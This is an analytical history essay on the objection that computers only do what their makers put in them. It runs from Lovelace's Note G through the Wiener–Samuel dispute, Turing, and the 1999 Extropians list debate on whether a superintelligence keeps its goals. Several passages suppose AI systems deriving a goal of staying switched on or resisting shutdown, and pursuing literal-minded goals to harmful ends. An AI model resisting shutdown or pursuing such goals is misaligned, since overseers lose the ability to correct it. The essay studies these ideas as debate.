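# The "Machines Only Do What You Put in Them" Objection to AI Risk, from 1843 to 2026

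## What the objection claims

One of the oldest arguments against fearing artificial intelligence, called *the objection* in this report, is that a computer does only what its makers put in it. According to this argument, a computer has no motives of its own because nobody gave it any, so it will not turn against the people who built it. Programmers, psychologists, neuroscientists, science journalists and subscribers to the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s and 2000s have all argued this way. The argument is still current. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) concludes that people have no reason to fear that an AI will develop a will to live, and then deceive or destroy them to avoid shutdown, unless they tell it to.

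The objection consists of three claims. The *execution claim* is that a computer's behaviour follows from its program, its data and its inputs. The *motive claim* is that a machine therefore has no goal that its designers did not supply. The *safety claim* is that machines therefore stay under their makers' control, or become dangerous only if someone makes them so. People usually make these claims together. *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, S. Abbas Raza's 2015 response to the website Edge's yearly question to scientists and writers, makes all three in a few paragraphs. Raza argues that if programmers write an AI's values, they also decide what it will want, and that nobody needs to worry about its goals diverging from ours. He adds that even robot soldiers would only carry out their creators' intentions, and so would threaten humanity no more than other weapons do.

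### What each claim takes for granted

Hardly anyone disputes the execution claim, hardware faults aside. Burck (1964) wrote in *Fortune*, in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, that a computer's conclusions "are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". But the makers write only part of what goes in. Data may come from strangers, and inputs come from whatever the machine encounters in use. Even if the output follows from everything that went in, it follows from what the makers put in only if they control the rest, or at least know it.

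Burck also thought that a programmer must spell out in minute detail how to do the task. That is a separate claim, about how people write programs, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, rejected it in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*. Minsky pointed out that a programmer who is unsure of the right procedure can have the computer generate new ones and give it advice about which to choose.

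Even if everything a machine does follows from its program, it could have goals its designers did not give it. A program can have consequences that are not written in it, just as the theorems of geometry are not among its axioms. The motive claim therefore needs the further premise that a goal, unlike a theorem or a chess move, can enter a machine only when somebody deliberately puts it there. People who make the objection seldom state this premise, and most of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

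The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already questioned the inference to safety in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a popular saying that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, from which people concluded that a man-made machine must remain continually subject to man. Wiener thought this conclusion required two further conditions, and a designer can fail to meet either without malice. First, people must understand what the machine is doing soon enough to intervene. He allowed that they might understand any machine "sooner or later", but the machine may have finished by then. Second, the purpose in the machine must be the one they really desire, not "a colorful imitation of it".

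### Three versions of the objection

The claims rarely appear in this bare form. Writers reach them by different routes, and an answer to one route may leave another untouched.

Programmers tend to start from how the machine works. In his post *Computers Don't Want*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) thinks of computing as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads symbols, follows simple instructions and writes symbols. Such a machine, he writes, "does not have wants or desires, all it does is follow its instructions". He accepts that computers can still be unpredictable, and cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding from a program's code whether its output will have a given non-trivial property. But he argues that complexity is not evidence of agency. He calls goal-oriented behaviour in an AI "a property of its training",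 and worries more about human misuse and misplaced trust. One reader replied under the post that following instructions at a low level might amount to agency at a higher one, and asked what made humans different. The programmer's version of the objection needs an answer to this, because describing the parts as following instructions does not by itself rule out describing the whole as an agent.

The evolutionary version appears in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), where the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. They say AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve such an instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* summarises the optimists'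 case similarly, as the view that humans might have reason to fear intelligences that evolved in distant galaxies, but not those that humans make themselves. This version does not depend on the execution claim, so it would apply equally to a machine whose workings nobody understood. It does require that natural selection be the only process that produces such drives, or that nothing in the making of an AI resemble natural selection closely enough to produce them too.

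The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, separates intelligence, the ability to find novel means to a goal, from the goal itself: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." A machine with the goal of mass destruction would therefore need a malevolent designer, and Pinker lists what that designer would have to do, from recruiting loyal and competent conspirators to escaping detection. He expects ordinary engineers to build in safeguards, as they do with table saws. This version of the objection assumes that bad goals come only from bad intentions. Pinker does consider a machine so good at achieving one of its programmed goals that it undermines the others, but he replies that AI progresses slowly, which leaves plenty of time for feedback and correction. That forecast is relevant to Wiener's worry about understanding a machine in time, but not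 to where goals come from.

### A different argument: that machines cannot think

All of these versions differ from the claim that machines cannot think or create, although people use the same slogans for both. *No Ghost in the Machine*, in The American Scholar, quotes Ada Lovelace's 1843 note that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She was writing about originality, not danger. Teaching material from The Open University grants the related claim that a machine is only as intelligent as its program, then asks whether it matters where the intelligence came from.

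The difference affects what counts as evidence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) recalled a cliché from early computing symposia, that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought it had helped explain the computers of the day to newcomers but was becoming less convincing, now that machines played draughts and proved elementary theorems, some of them more neatly than the programmers would have managed. That is a fair reply to someone who denies that machines can be original, but it doesn't answer Pinker, who accepts that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind and still sees no reason for it to want power.

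### A route planner and a bridge

A small invented case makes the remaining terms concrete. A delivery firm installs a route planner and tells it only to minimise travel time. The planner stores the city as a network of road segments. For any route *r* it adds up the expected minutes $t_e$ on each segment *e*,

$$T(r) = \sum_{e \in r} t_e,$$

and returns the route with the smallest total. Two routes lead from the depot to the hospital. They share 20 minutes of ordinary streets, and then one crosses the river by a bridge and the other by a tunnel. Driving over the bridge takes two minutes. But it is a drawbridge, it lifts for ships, and the vans' past trips show an average of 14 minutes to get across. The tunnel takes nine. The totals are 34 minutes and 29, so the planner sends every van through the tunnel. Nobody at the firm or the software company has ever mentioned the bridge.

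The *program* here is the set of instructions that people wrote: add the minutes, compare the totals, return the smallest. The 14 minutes is a *learned parameter*, a number the system calculates from examples rather than one a programmer supplies. The planner's parameters are easy to interpret because each one corresponds to a stretch of road. A modern neural network may have billions of parameters, and few of them mean anything to a person inspecting them one at a time. The philosopher David Chalmers once said of such networks that "we only design it at a low level" and hope for complex behaviour at higher levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, similarly argue in *Grown, Not Crafted*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs are code running on computers but differ from software that people craft by hand.

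Short travel time is the planner's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Avoiding the bridge is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because doing so helps it reach another goal. (People on the mailing lists often wrote "supergoal" and "subgoal".) Only the instrumental goal depends on conditions at the bridge. If the harbour closes to shipping and new trips bring the bridge's average down to two minutes, the planner will send the vans over the bridge again, but it will still prefer short trips. Real machines pursued instrumental goals long ago. According to The New York Review of Books, the robot Shakey was ordered in 1971 to knock a box off a platform it could not reach, so it pushed a ramp to the platform, drove up it and shoved the box to the floor.

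A route planner can be said to have goals in a behavioural sense, even if it feels no desire. Good pointed out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, whether or not they feel anything. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the same way in the "Learning to Want" chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for behaviour that reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts when obstacles appear. Fortnow would call this metaphor. But the behavioural sense is the one that matters for the safety claim. If "motive" means a felt desire, the motive claim could be true and still offer no protection, since a missile without feelings also reaches its target.

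The objection covered instrumental goals early on. In 1960 Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program that learned to beat him, replied to Wiener that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel meant this as reassurance, but in 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned of the same derivation in Quanta Magazine. He said that an intelligent agent that can form subgoals will see that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will "derive this goal" without anyone supplying it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied there that a person sent to fetch coffee does not start amassing the world's resources. Whether many different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones, the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, is a question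 for later.

### Was the detour "put in"?

In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) discussed a puzzle of this kind from Daniel Dennett. The designer of a chess program had said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This helped predict the rival's play, yet nothing in the program corresponded to such a rule. Cummins offered several explanations. In one, the program has only some rather poor tactics for controlling the centre, good opponents exploit them, and the queen then has to come out to protect the knights. He compared this with directions to his house that consist only of left turns, right turns and counted intersections. The directions fix where he lives, but nobody could find out where that is without following them or tracing them on a map. The information is "as much in the map or geography" as in the directions.

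The detour likewise comes from the instruction to save time, combined with a river, a shipping schedule and the records of vans that waited. Whether somebody put the detour in depends on what "put in" means.

If the objection means that a machine's behaviour follows from everything that went into it, then the detour was put in, and so was everything else any computer has ever done. On this causal reading, the premise is trivially true and no experiment could count against it. For the same reason, it gives no assurance of safety, because a machine that ruined its owner would also be acting on its program and its data. If brains are physical systems, as Pinker holds, something similar is true of people.

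On Samuel's narrower reading, a goal counts as put in if it serves some further goal that a person supplied. The detour still counts, as would any other means to a supplied end, however unwelcome. The objection is therefore again true by definition for instrumental goals, but for final goals it is a factual claim that no machine will ever pursue for its own sake something its makers did not specify. A trained system that did so would refute that claim.

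"Put in" may also mean that the goal is written down somewhere. In that sense, nobody put in the detour, and the rival's programmer didn't put in the early queen. People can check whether a goal is written down by inspecting the program and its stored data, at least where they can read them.

Suppose instead that "put in" means "intended". The tunnel charges a toll. The detour is what the firm wanted if it will gladly pay the toll to save five minutes, but not if the toll eats up the profit on each delivery. The program, the parameters and the route are identical in both cases, so reading the code can't reveal whether the machine is doing what its owners meant. One has to ask the owners, and they may not have thought about the toll before they were charged.

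The objection can also be a claim about foresight. An engineer with the trip records could have predicted the detour in an afternoon. Rice's theorem does not forbid that, since it excludes only a method that would work for every program. Only experience with systems that have billions of learned parameters can settle how far the same holds for them, and how often the prediction would come before the behaviour.

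The execution claim establishes only the causal reading. The safety claim requires either the readings that involve intention and foresight or a separate reason to expect a machine's unintended behavior to be harmless. The evolutionary and designer's versions of the objection are attempts to supply that reason. Both make predictions that could fail, for example if a machine resisted being switched off even though nobody had bred it for survival and its builders had no bad intentions.

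## From Lovelace to Wiener and Samuel, 1843 to 1960

### Lovelace's Note G

In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated an article by L. F. Menabrea on the Analytical Engine and published it with long notes she had added. The engine was a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Punched cards were to control it. Some would set the operation, such as addition or multiplication, and others would select the columns that held the numbers.

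Lovelace's denial that the engine could originate anything comes near the start of Note G, the last of her notes, which Classics in the History of Psychology reprints. She was warning readers against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She thought people tend to overrate a new thing and then undervalue it when they find they expected too much. She wrote that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any mathematical truths.

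A person can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. In Note F Lovelace stressed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. She gave the example of the moon's motion, for which astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients. Their results agreed exactly, in sign and amount, for only 101 of them, and she expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation. Note G sets out a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in analysis. The engine finishes if the seventh operation gives zero and carries on if it gives a larger number. Twenty-five operation cards are enough to calculate any number of terms in the sequence.

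Lovelace therefore held that people supply the procedure, but not that they foresee its results. The engine would have been of little use if they did. She worried that the public would expect too much of the engine and then lose interest, not that it might do harm.

### Hartree and Turing

The physicist Douglas Hartree revived her sentence a century later. Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, describes Hartree's dispute with the mathematician Alan Turing, which ran from 1946 to 1951. Hartree valued the new computers for their speed and expected people to use them in physics, logistics, energy and warfare. Turing expected them to outdo people intellectually, and Hartree used Lovelace's notes to play this down. One question in dispute, according to Gonçalves, was whether such hopes for machines belonged to a fashion for decrying "human reason" that "leads straight to Nazism".

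Hartree was more cautious in his 1949 book on calculating machines. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) quotes his view that Lovelace's statement does not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or that could acquire something like a conditioned reflex and learn from it. Hartree thought it an exciting question whether anyone could build such equipment, and claimed only that the machines of the time did not seem to have this property. Turing agreed, but pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that thought for itself. Lovelace had no evidence that would lead her to expect this.

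Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, which is a version of the objection. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and made mistakes. This reply is weak by itself, since a more careful person would have been surprised less often. But Turing also explained why people find the objection convincing. He thought philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Anyone who assumes this will think that a programmer who knows the program already knows what it will do.

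Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. When someone gave it a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone who hadn't seen the program to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He could have worked out any reply himself, given time, so the challenge shows the limits of observing a program from outside.

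Turing's other answer to Lovelace was that machines might learn. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines mattered to Turing mainly as an answer to Lovelace, and that he did not intend them to answer the separate objection from mathematical logic. Turing proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. He added that these definitions did not assume the machine had feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

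Turing resolved the apparent paradox of a machine changing its own rules by distinguishing two kinds of rule. The rules that describe how the machine will react whatever happens to it stay fixed. Learning changes lesser rules, which are valid only temporarily, and he suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. The execution claim therefore still holds for a machine that learns. But Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Given this, he found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. In a footnote he observed that Lovelace's own sentence does not contain the word "only".

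He also compared the education of machines with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. This bears on Zador and LeCun's evolutionary version of the objection, because it means that machines can still be selected without natural selection. It does not refute them, since an experimenter selects machines for whatever he wants them to do, which need not include staying alive.

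Turing described how a machine might arrive at orders that nobody had explicitly given it. Suppose the teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine already treats everything the teacher says as true. It can combine the two to derive an order to do its homework, and its construction then makes it start. Turing thought other orders, such as an order not to use a slow method when a quicker one is known, might come from an authority or from the machine itself, as it generalised from experience.

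Turing meant all this to show that machines might think. His bibliography lists *Erewhon*, the Samuel Butler novel that contains the "Book of the Machines", and in radio broadcasts in 1951 he discussed what intelligent machines might mean for humanity. But his replies to Lovelace concern originality and learning. Someone could accept them in full and still think that a learning machine would remain under its teacher's control.

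### Wiener and the draughts program

Wiener attacked that supposition in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May. He complained that people who trusted the popular saying that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. He rejected this attitude "in its entirety". He argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and may be "both effective and dangerous" when they do.

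Wiener's main evidence was a program that played draughts, or checkers. He credited it to IBM without naming its author, Arthur Samuel, who worked there. A photograph in Burck's article shows Samuel playing against it in 1959, on an IBM 7090. A machine can work through every possibility in a simple game such as noughts and crosses, but in draughts it has to judge positions by signs of who is doing well, much as a good human player does. Wiener's examples are the value of the pieces won or lost, command of the pieces, and mobility. The programmer gives each a numerical weight, and the machine chooses the move with the highest total.

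A cut-down version with two factors shows how this works. Let *p* be the number of pieces by which the machine is ahead, and *m* the number of extra moves it has available compared with its opponent. The machine scores the position that each move would produce as

$$V = w_1 p + w_2 m,$$

where the programmer has set the weights at $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 1$. One move captures a piece but leaves the machine cramped, with four fewer moves than its opponent. This scores 10 − 4 = 6. Another move captures nothing but leaves the machine with five more moves than its opponent, and scores 5. The machine takes the piece.

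A machine with fixed weights will always make the same choice in the same position, and an opponent who notices this can set traps for it. A learning machine reviews the record between games and looks for the weights that best fit the games it won, as opposed to those it lost or drew. It then plays with the new weights. Suppose they are 8 and 2. The capture now scores 8 − 8 = 0 and the quiet move scores 10, so the machine leaves the piece alone, even though nobody has told it to turn down captures of this kind.

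According to Wiener, draughts-playing machines were markedly better at the game than the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He found originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted the factors in their strategy, although the list of factors was fixed.

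The word "completely" matters here. The programmer could no longer beat the machine or predict its moves, but he could still switch it off, erase its weights or change its list of factors. The machine also remained clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because it used the same strategy throughout the game and the signs it relied on earlier mean less on a nearly empty board. Wiener thought that a second search for weights, to use once few pieces remained, might fix this, but someone would have had to add it. The program is good evidence that a machine can outplay its author by methods he did not choose, but rather weak evidence that it can escape his control.

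### Speed and literal-minded goals

Wiener needed further premises to get from surprising moves to danger, and the most important was that people may react too late. A driver who sees a wall too late may hit it even if the brakes work. Wiener compared people in charge of fast machines to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because they get no information about where their limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener thought learning makes this harder because the designer no longer effectively understands how the machine reaches its conclusions or what its tactics are for.

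The other premise is that machines take their goals literally. Wiener illustrated this with stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The sorcerer's apprentice gets a broom to carry water but does not know the words to stop it. Wiener's industrial equivalent is a bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity. It may make so many bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

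Oddly, the factory example requires neither learning nor great speed. The owner has months to check his warehouse, and a competent one would. Pinker's later reply, that engineers will have time for feedback and correction, works well against this example but less well against Wiener's military one. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to control the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real wars, since enough of those to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already. They would have to learn from war games, with rules for victory written by people. If those rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The Less Wrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* later quoted this passage for its strong overlap with that forum's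 discussions of AI risk.

In each of these cases, people gave the machine its final goal. The factory makes bottles because its owner asked for bottles. Wiener could therefore have accepted the motive claim and kept nearly all of his argument, because he was disputing the inference from that claim to the conclusion that machines are safe.

Only Wiener's comparison with slavery goes further. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher dominating a less intelligent Roman owner, and expected something similar as machines came to operate at a higher psychological level. This is the weakest part of the paper, because the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would come to have any. A critic could fairly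 say that he assumed what the objection denies.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the abridged text that Today in Science History prints, he responds to Wiener's fairy tales by saying that a machine is not a genie, doesn't work by magic and has no will. He repeats the saying that Wiener had rejected, that nothing comes out of a machine that wasn't put in, and makes an exception only for the occasional malfunction. He allows a machine "subsidiary intentions", but says they are derived from the programmer's own by "following rules specified by the programmer".

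His draughts program fits this description well. Samuel wrote the rules by which it adjusted its weights. In the two-factor version, those rules and the record of play produced the new weights of 8 and 2, which led the program to refuse to capture. Samuel wanted the program to win, so he would hardly have regarded losing to it as a rebellion.

Wiener thought the same program's creator could no longer follow what it was doing. The two accounts are compatible, because Samuel traced where the machine's intentions came from, while Wiener asked whether people would understand those intentions in time and whether they had stated them properly. Answering Samuel's question does little to settle Wiener's, as the bottle factory shows. The machine derived its production schedule from the owner's goal of high productivity, using rules that somebody had specified, and the owner still went bankrupt.

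Draughts was an unusually favourable example for Samuel. The rules define winning completely, so the goal he gave the machine was exactly the one he wanted it to have, and a bad move could at worst lose a game. Wiener worried about cases like war, where no rules define winning and people have to invent a score to stand for what they want. We cannot learn from a draughts program how often they will get that score wrong.

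Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Wiener's main argument requires neither belief. A machine without a will can still pursue a badly stated goal too quickly for anyone to stop it, whether or not its owner has one. Samuel's dilemma has some force against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves, where Wiener wrote as though machines might come to dominate their masters. Even there, some people would readily accept that human actions are mechanical.

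Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with the phrase "subsidiary intentions." It covers instrumental goals that nobody wrote down and that the programmer might not have been able to list, such as keeping the pieces mobile even when that means forgoing a capture. Staying switched on, a goal Hinton expects an agent to derive, would also be a subsidiary intention, and Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a wide range of goals lead to such aims. We could use Samuel's principle to say whose intention the goal of staying on was, but that would not help anyone switch the machine off.

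Samuel could have pointed to the limits of his program. It could change the weights on its factors, but every factor described the board. None represented the power switch, the programmer or the length of the experiment, so no reweighting could have produced a policy of keeping the power on. This is a better reason to trust the machine than the origin of its intentions, and it would hold even if the program had acquired its goal of winning by accident. However, it applies to draughts programs, not to machines in general. A machine that represents more of the world can derive more from its goals, and the factors in a trained neural network do not come from a programmer's short list.

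### Samuel's later comments

Neither man changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and thought people should hand over some of their perplexing problems to machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener returned to the moral questions that cybernetics raised, and wrote in the preface that unemployment from automation was no longer conjecture.

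Samuel returned to the dispute in March 1981, long after Wiener's death, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a paper Wiener had written in about 1952. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called the paper level-headed, in contrast to Wiener's later article in *Science*, and wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers would contribute so much to human progress.

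In the early paper, Wiener sounded rather like Samuel. He wrote that the dangers of the machine came not from an independent will but from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", partly because machines were far less complex than the brain. By 1981 this was a poor reason, as Samuel knew. Chip makers were promising a million circuit elements on a square centimetre, and Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. Yet in a revised version dated a day later, Samuel added that although computers had become more complex, Wiener's conclusion was "still valid". He gave no new reason there, though he could have used the 1960 argument that a machine has no will, however complex it is.

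Draft passages in the same file accuse those who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings". This is reasonable as a complaint about blame, since the owner of the bottle factory and the sorcerer's apprentice have only themselves to blame. But Wiener had warned of harm, and his warning in 1960 still relied largely on human failings, because people state their purposes badly and notice too late.

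The twenty years of experience that Samuel cited are some evidence for his view. Computers had spread widely without a catastrophe, and anyone who had expected one soon after 1960 was wrong. But Wiener's warning applied to machines that learn, act faster than people can follow and have badly stated goals. Samuel did not say how many of the computers in use by 1981 were of that kind. He suspected that progress in chips would have alarmed Wiener still more.

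## The Extropians list in early 1999: would a superintelligence keep the goals it was given?

Samuel trusted machines because their intentions came from people. Most of Wiener's examples concerned machines that pursue people's stated goals too faithfully. Both men largely assumed that a machine would keep the goals it was given. In February and March 1999, a group of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence) argued about that assumption by email.

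The Extropians list was the email list of a transhumanist movement and began in the early 1990s. Its members included the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. In early 1999 Yudkowsky was nineteen and had written a design called "Coding a Transhuman AI". Bostrom was finishing a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics.

Many of the list's members knew the work of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The list debated this "singularity" with him in September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge held that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than earlier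 advances. Finney replied that a butterfly understands nothing about human society but still does well to avoid large animals, so people might be able to predict some of what a far greater intelligence would do. Whether a superintelligence would keep the goals it was given is a prediction of this kind.

Members also read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in *The Age of Robots* (1993) expected the first general-purpose robots to act as "literal-minded slaves" and their distant descendants to become humanity's "worthy successor". He thought the change would begin early, with robots of the 2010s that would learn through sets of conditioning programs too entangled for anyone to predict accurately. He also thought this conditioning might block an entire application program that a robot's owner had installed, if the program kept producing bad results.

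### A sentence in the Transhumanist FAQ

On 20 February 1999, Bostrom presented the list with a document of more than 15,000 words, to which at least 50 people had contributed (*The FAQ is completed!*, Bostrom 1999). It included a one-sentence proposal to make tolerance and respect for human well-being core elements of a superintelligence's programming, as part of an "inviolable moral code". Yudkowsky asked for a note that some people thought this was a hideous mistake from a programming perspective, and that some also doubted its morality.

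Yudkowsky had suggested that Moravec might agree with him. But Bostrom's reply of 21 February quoted Moravec's new book, *Robot*, which makes the motive claim in its most confident form. Moravec wrote that every nuance of robots' motivation is "a design choice", and that people could build them to enjoy serving humankind. Yudkowsky answered the same day that it had probably not occurred to Moravec that goals could arise on their own, and wondered what would happen when those goals conflicted with the designers' goals.

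On 23 February, another member, Billy Brown, criticised the FAQ in *FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)* (Brown 1999). He argued that posthumans, the FAQ's word for beings far beyond present human abilities, would be fully sentient, so fixing their morality in advance would be mind control. He also thought it would fail in the long run. He accepted that people can program non-sentient machines to do their bidding, but doubted that any prohibition could bind a society of superintelligent, self-modifying beings forever.

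Bostrom compared building values into a machine to raising a child. He argued that parents who instil good values do not override an existing person's wishes, because they are helping to determine which person will exist. Brown thought a better comparison was religious parents who give their child a neural implant that prevents the child from ever abandoning their faith.

Bostrom was not proposing an implant of that kind. He explained on 24 February that the machine should be able to think about morality and even change its fundamental values, but that it would not want to change them. A superintelligence that respected human rights would leave people unharmed because it did not want to harm them. Brown replied that the word "inviolable" had misled him, and he accepted much of the proposal. After that the moral quarrel mattered less, but they still had to settle whether a superintelligence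 would in fact keep the goals it was given. The objection depends on the answer, because nobody can infer a machine's future conduct from the goals its makers supplied unless it keeps those goals. *FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)* (den Otter, 1999) put forward a third position, which was to build no separate superintelligences and to work instead on uploading human minds into computers.

### Reading values as their authors meant them

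Even a machine that keeps its values may apply them in ways nobody wanted. On 25 February Brown discussed this problem for increasingly capable machines. A simple automaton needs only simple safeguards, such as stopping when its bumper touches something. A robot that can plan how to carry out the order "go paint the fence" needs limits on its methods, such as a rule against stealing the paint. A rule against harming humans requires definitions of "harm" and "human" that will fail in unusual cases.

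Brown expected worse from a machine that generated its own goals. It might start from the principle that harming humans is wrong, extend this to all sentient life and then to all living things, and conclude that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. If it also believed that force is permissible to prevent murder, it might blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. Brown used the example to argue that a set of principles does not determine the conclusions an agent will draw from them, though he did not think this particular outcome likely.

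Bostrom thought people could easily avoid such results by giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret all its values "the way its human creators intended them". He suggested that superintelligence paradoxically makes the problem easier, because people can state its values in ordinary language. Two months earlier, Bostrom (1998) had similarly proposed defining a moral system that places great value on human survival and giving the machine a strong desire to live by it. The machine could work out for itself how people meant the system to apply.

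This is a better answer to Wiener's bottle factory than Pinker's appeal to gradual correction, because a machine that wanted to do what its owner meant would stop making bottles without waiting for him to notice the problem. But somebody must first install that desire correctly, and Bostrom did not explain how. People also don't always have an intention for the machine to consult. Brown replied on 26 February that even people who share a philosophy argue bitterly about its practical consequences, and that an AI smarter than its makers would see implications they had never considered.

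### Could reasoning alone produce goals?

Yudkowsky thought that supplied goals would run into competition from the machine's own reasoning. His argument concerns the *goal system*, the part of an AI that assigns values to outcomes and uses them to choose actions. In the standard form, the AI gives each possible outcome *s* a value *V(s)*, estimates how likely each action *a* is to lead to it, and chooses the action with the highest expected value:

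$$E(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,V(s).$$

On 23 February Yudkowsky claimed that posthumans "will find their own goals", whatever goals they start with. He thought even an AI with no goals, whose values would all be zero, could have a reason to act. He compared choice to a heat engine, since a choice depends on a difference in desirability as an engine depends on a difference in temperature. He thought an AI would always have some difference to work with unless it was certain that everything was equally desirable.

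Yudkowsky's post of the next day gave the derivation. The AI starts with a blank slate and considers two possibilities. Either at least one goal really has a value other than zero, with some unknown probability *p*, or all goals are worthless. In the second case no choice makes any difference. If $v_a$ is the value of an action in the first case, its expected value is therefore

$$E(a) = p\,v_a + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p\,v_a,$$

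and the difference between two actions is

$$E(a) - E(b) = p\,(v_a - v_b).$$

As long as *p* is greater than zero, its size doesn't affect which action the AI prefers. If $v_a$ is 5 and $v_b$ is 2, the AI prefers the first action whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.01. The AI can therefore act as if some goal *G* has value without believing that one does.

The AI still has to find out what *G* is. Yudkowsky thought it would have general rules about goals, for example that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. Applying this rule to *G* gives the AI its first concrete aim, to think about *G*. He called goals that arise from reasoning in this way "Interim" and goals that programmers impose at the start "Arbitrary".

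The two kinds could conflict even when they had the same aim. Suppose programmers give an AI the goal of making humans happy. The AI knows they did this and may take it as some evidence that human happiness is worth pursuing. That gives it a second, independent reason to pursue the goal, probably with slightly different priorities. Yudkowsky worried that even a conflict this trivial might drive an AI insane. He preferred to give the AI knowledge and explain the reasons for a goal, so that it would arrive at the goal on its own.

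Bostrom found two faults in the derivation. First, after cancelling *p*, the AI still does not know whether $v_a$ is greater than $v_b$. Second, an AI that knows nothing about objective values cannot assume that looking for them is good, because the search itself might have a very negative value. If the search is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, its expected value is zero and the AI has no reason to undertake it. Yudkowsky did say that the AI would need some knowledge before it could make particular choices, so this objection limits his argument without refuting it.

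Bostrom's other, deeper criticism rests on his view that an agent is rational if it maximises expected utility according to its present preferences, so someone who would rather play the computer game *Duke Nukem* than search for objective values is not being irrational. Similarly, an AI may believe that *G* has value without being motivated to pursue it, unless something in its construction turns beliefs about value into choices. Yudkowsky's design includes such a mechanism, because the programmer has built the system to act on whatever it judges valuable. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows how an AI could acquire particular goals that nobody listed, but not how reasoning could motivate a machine that has no such mechanism.

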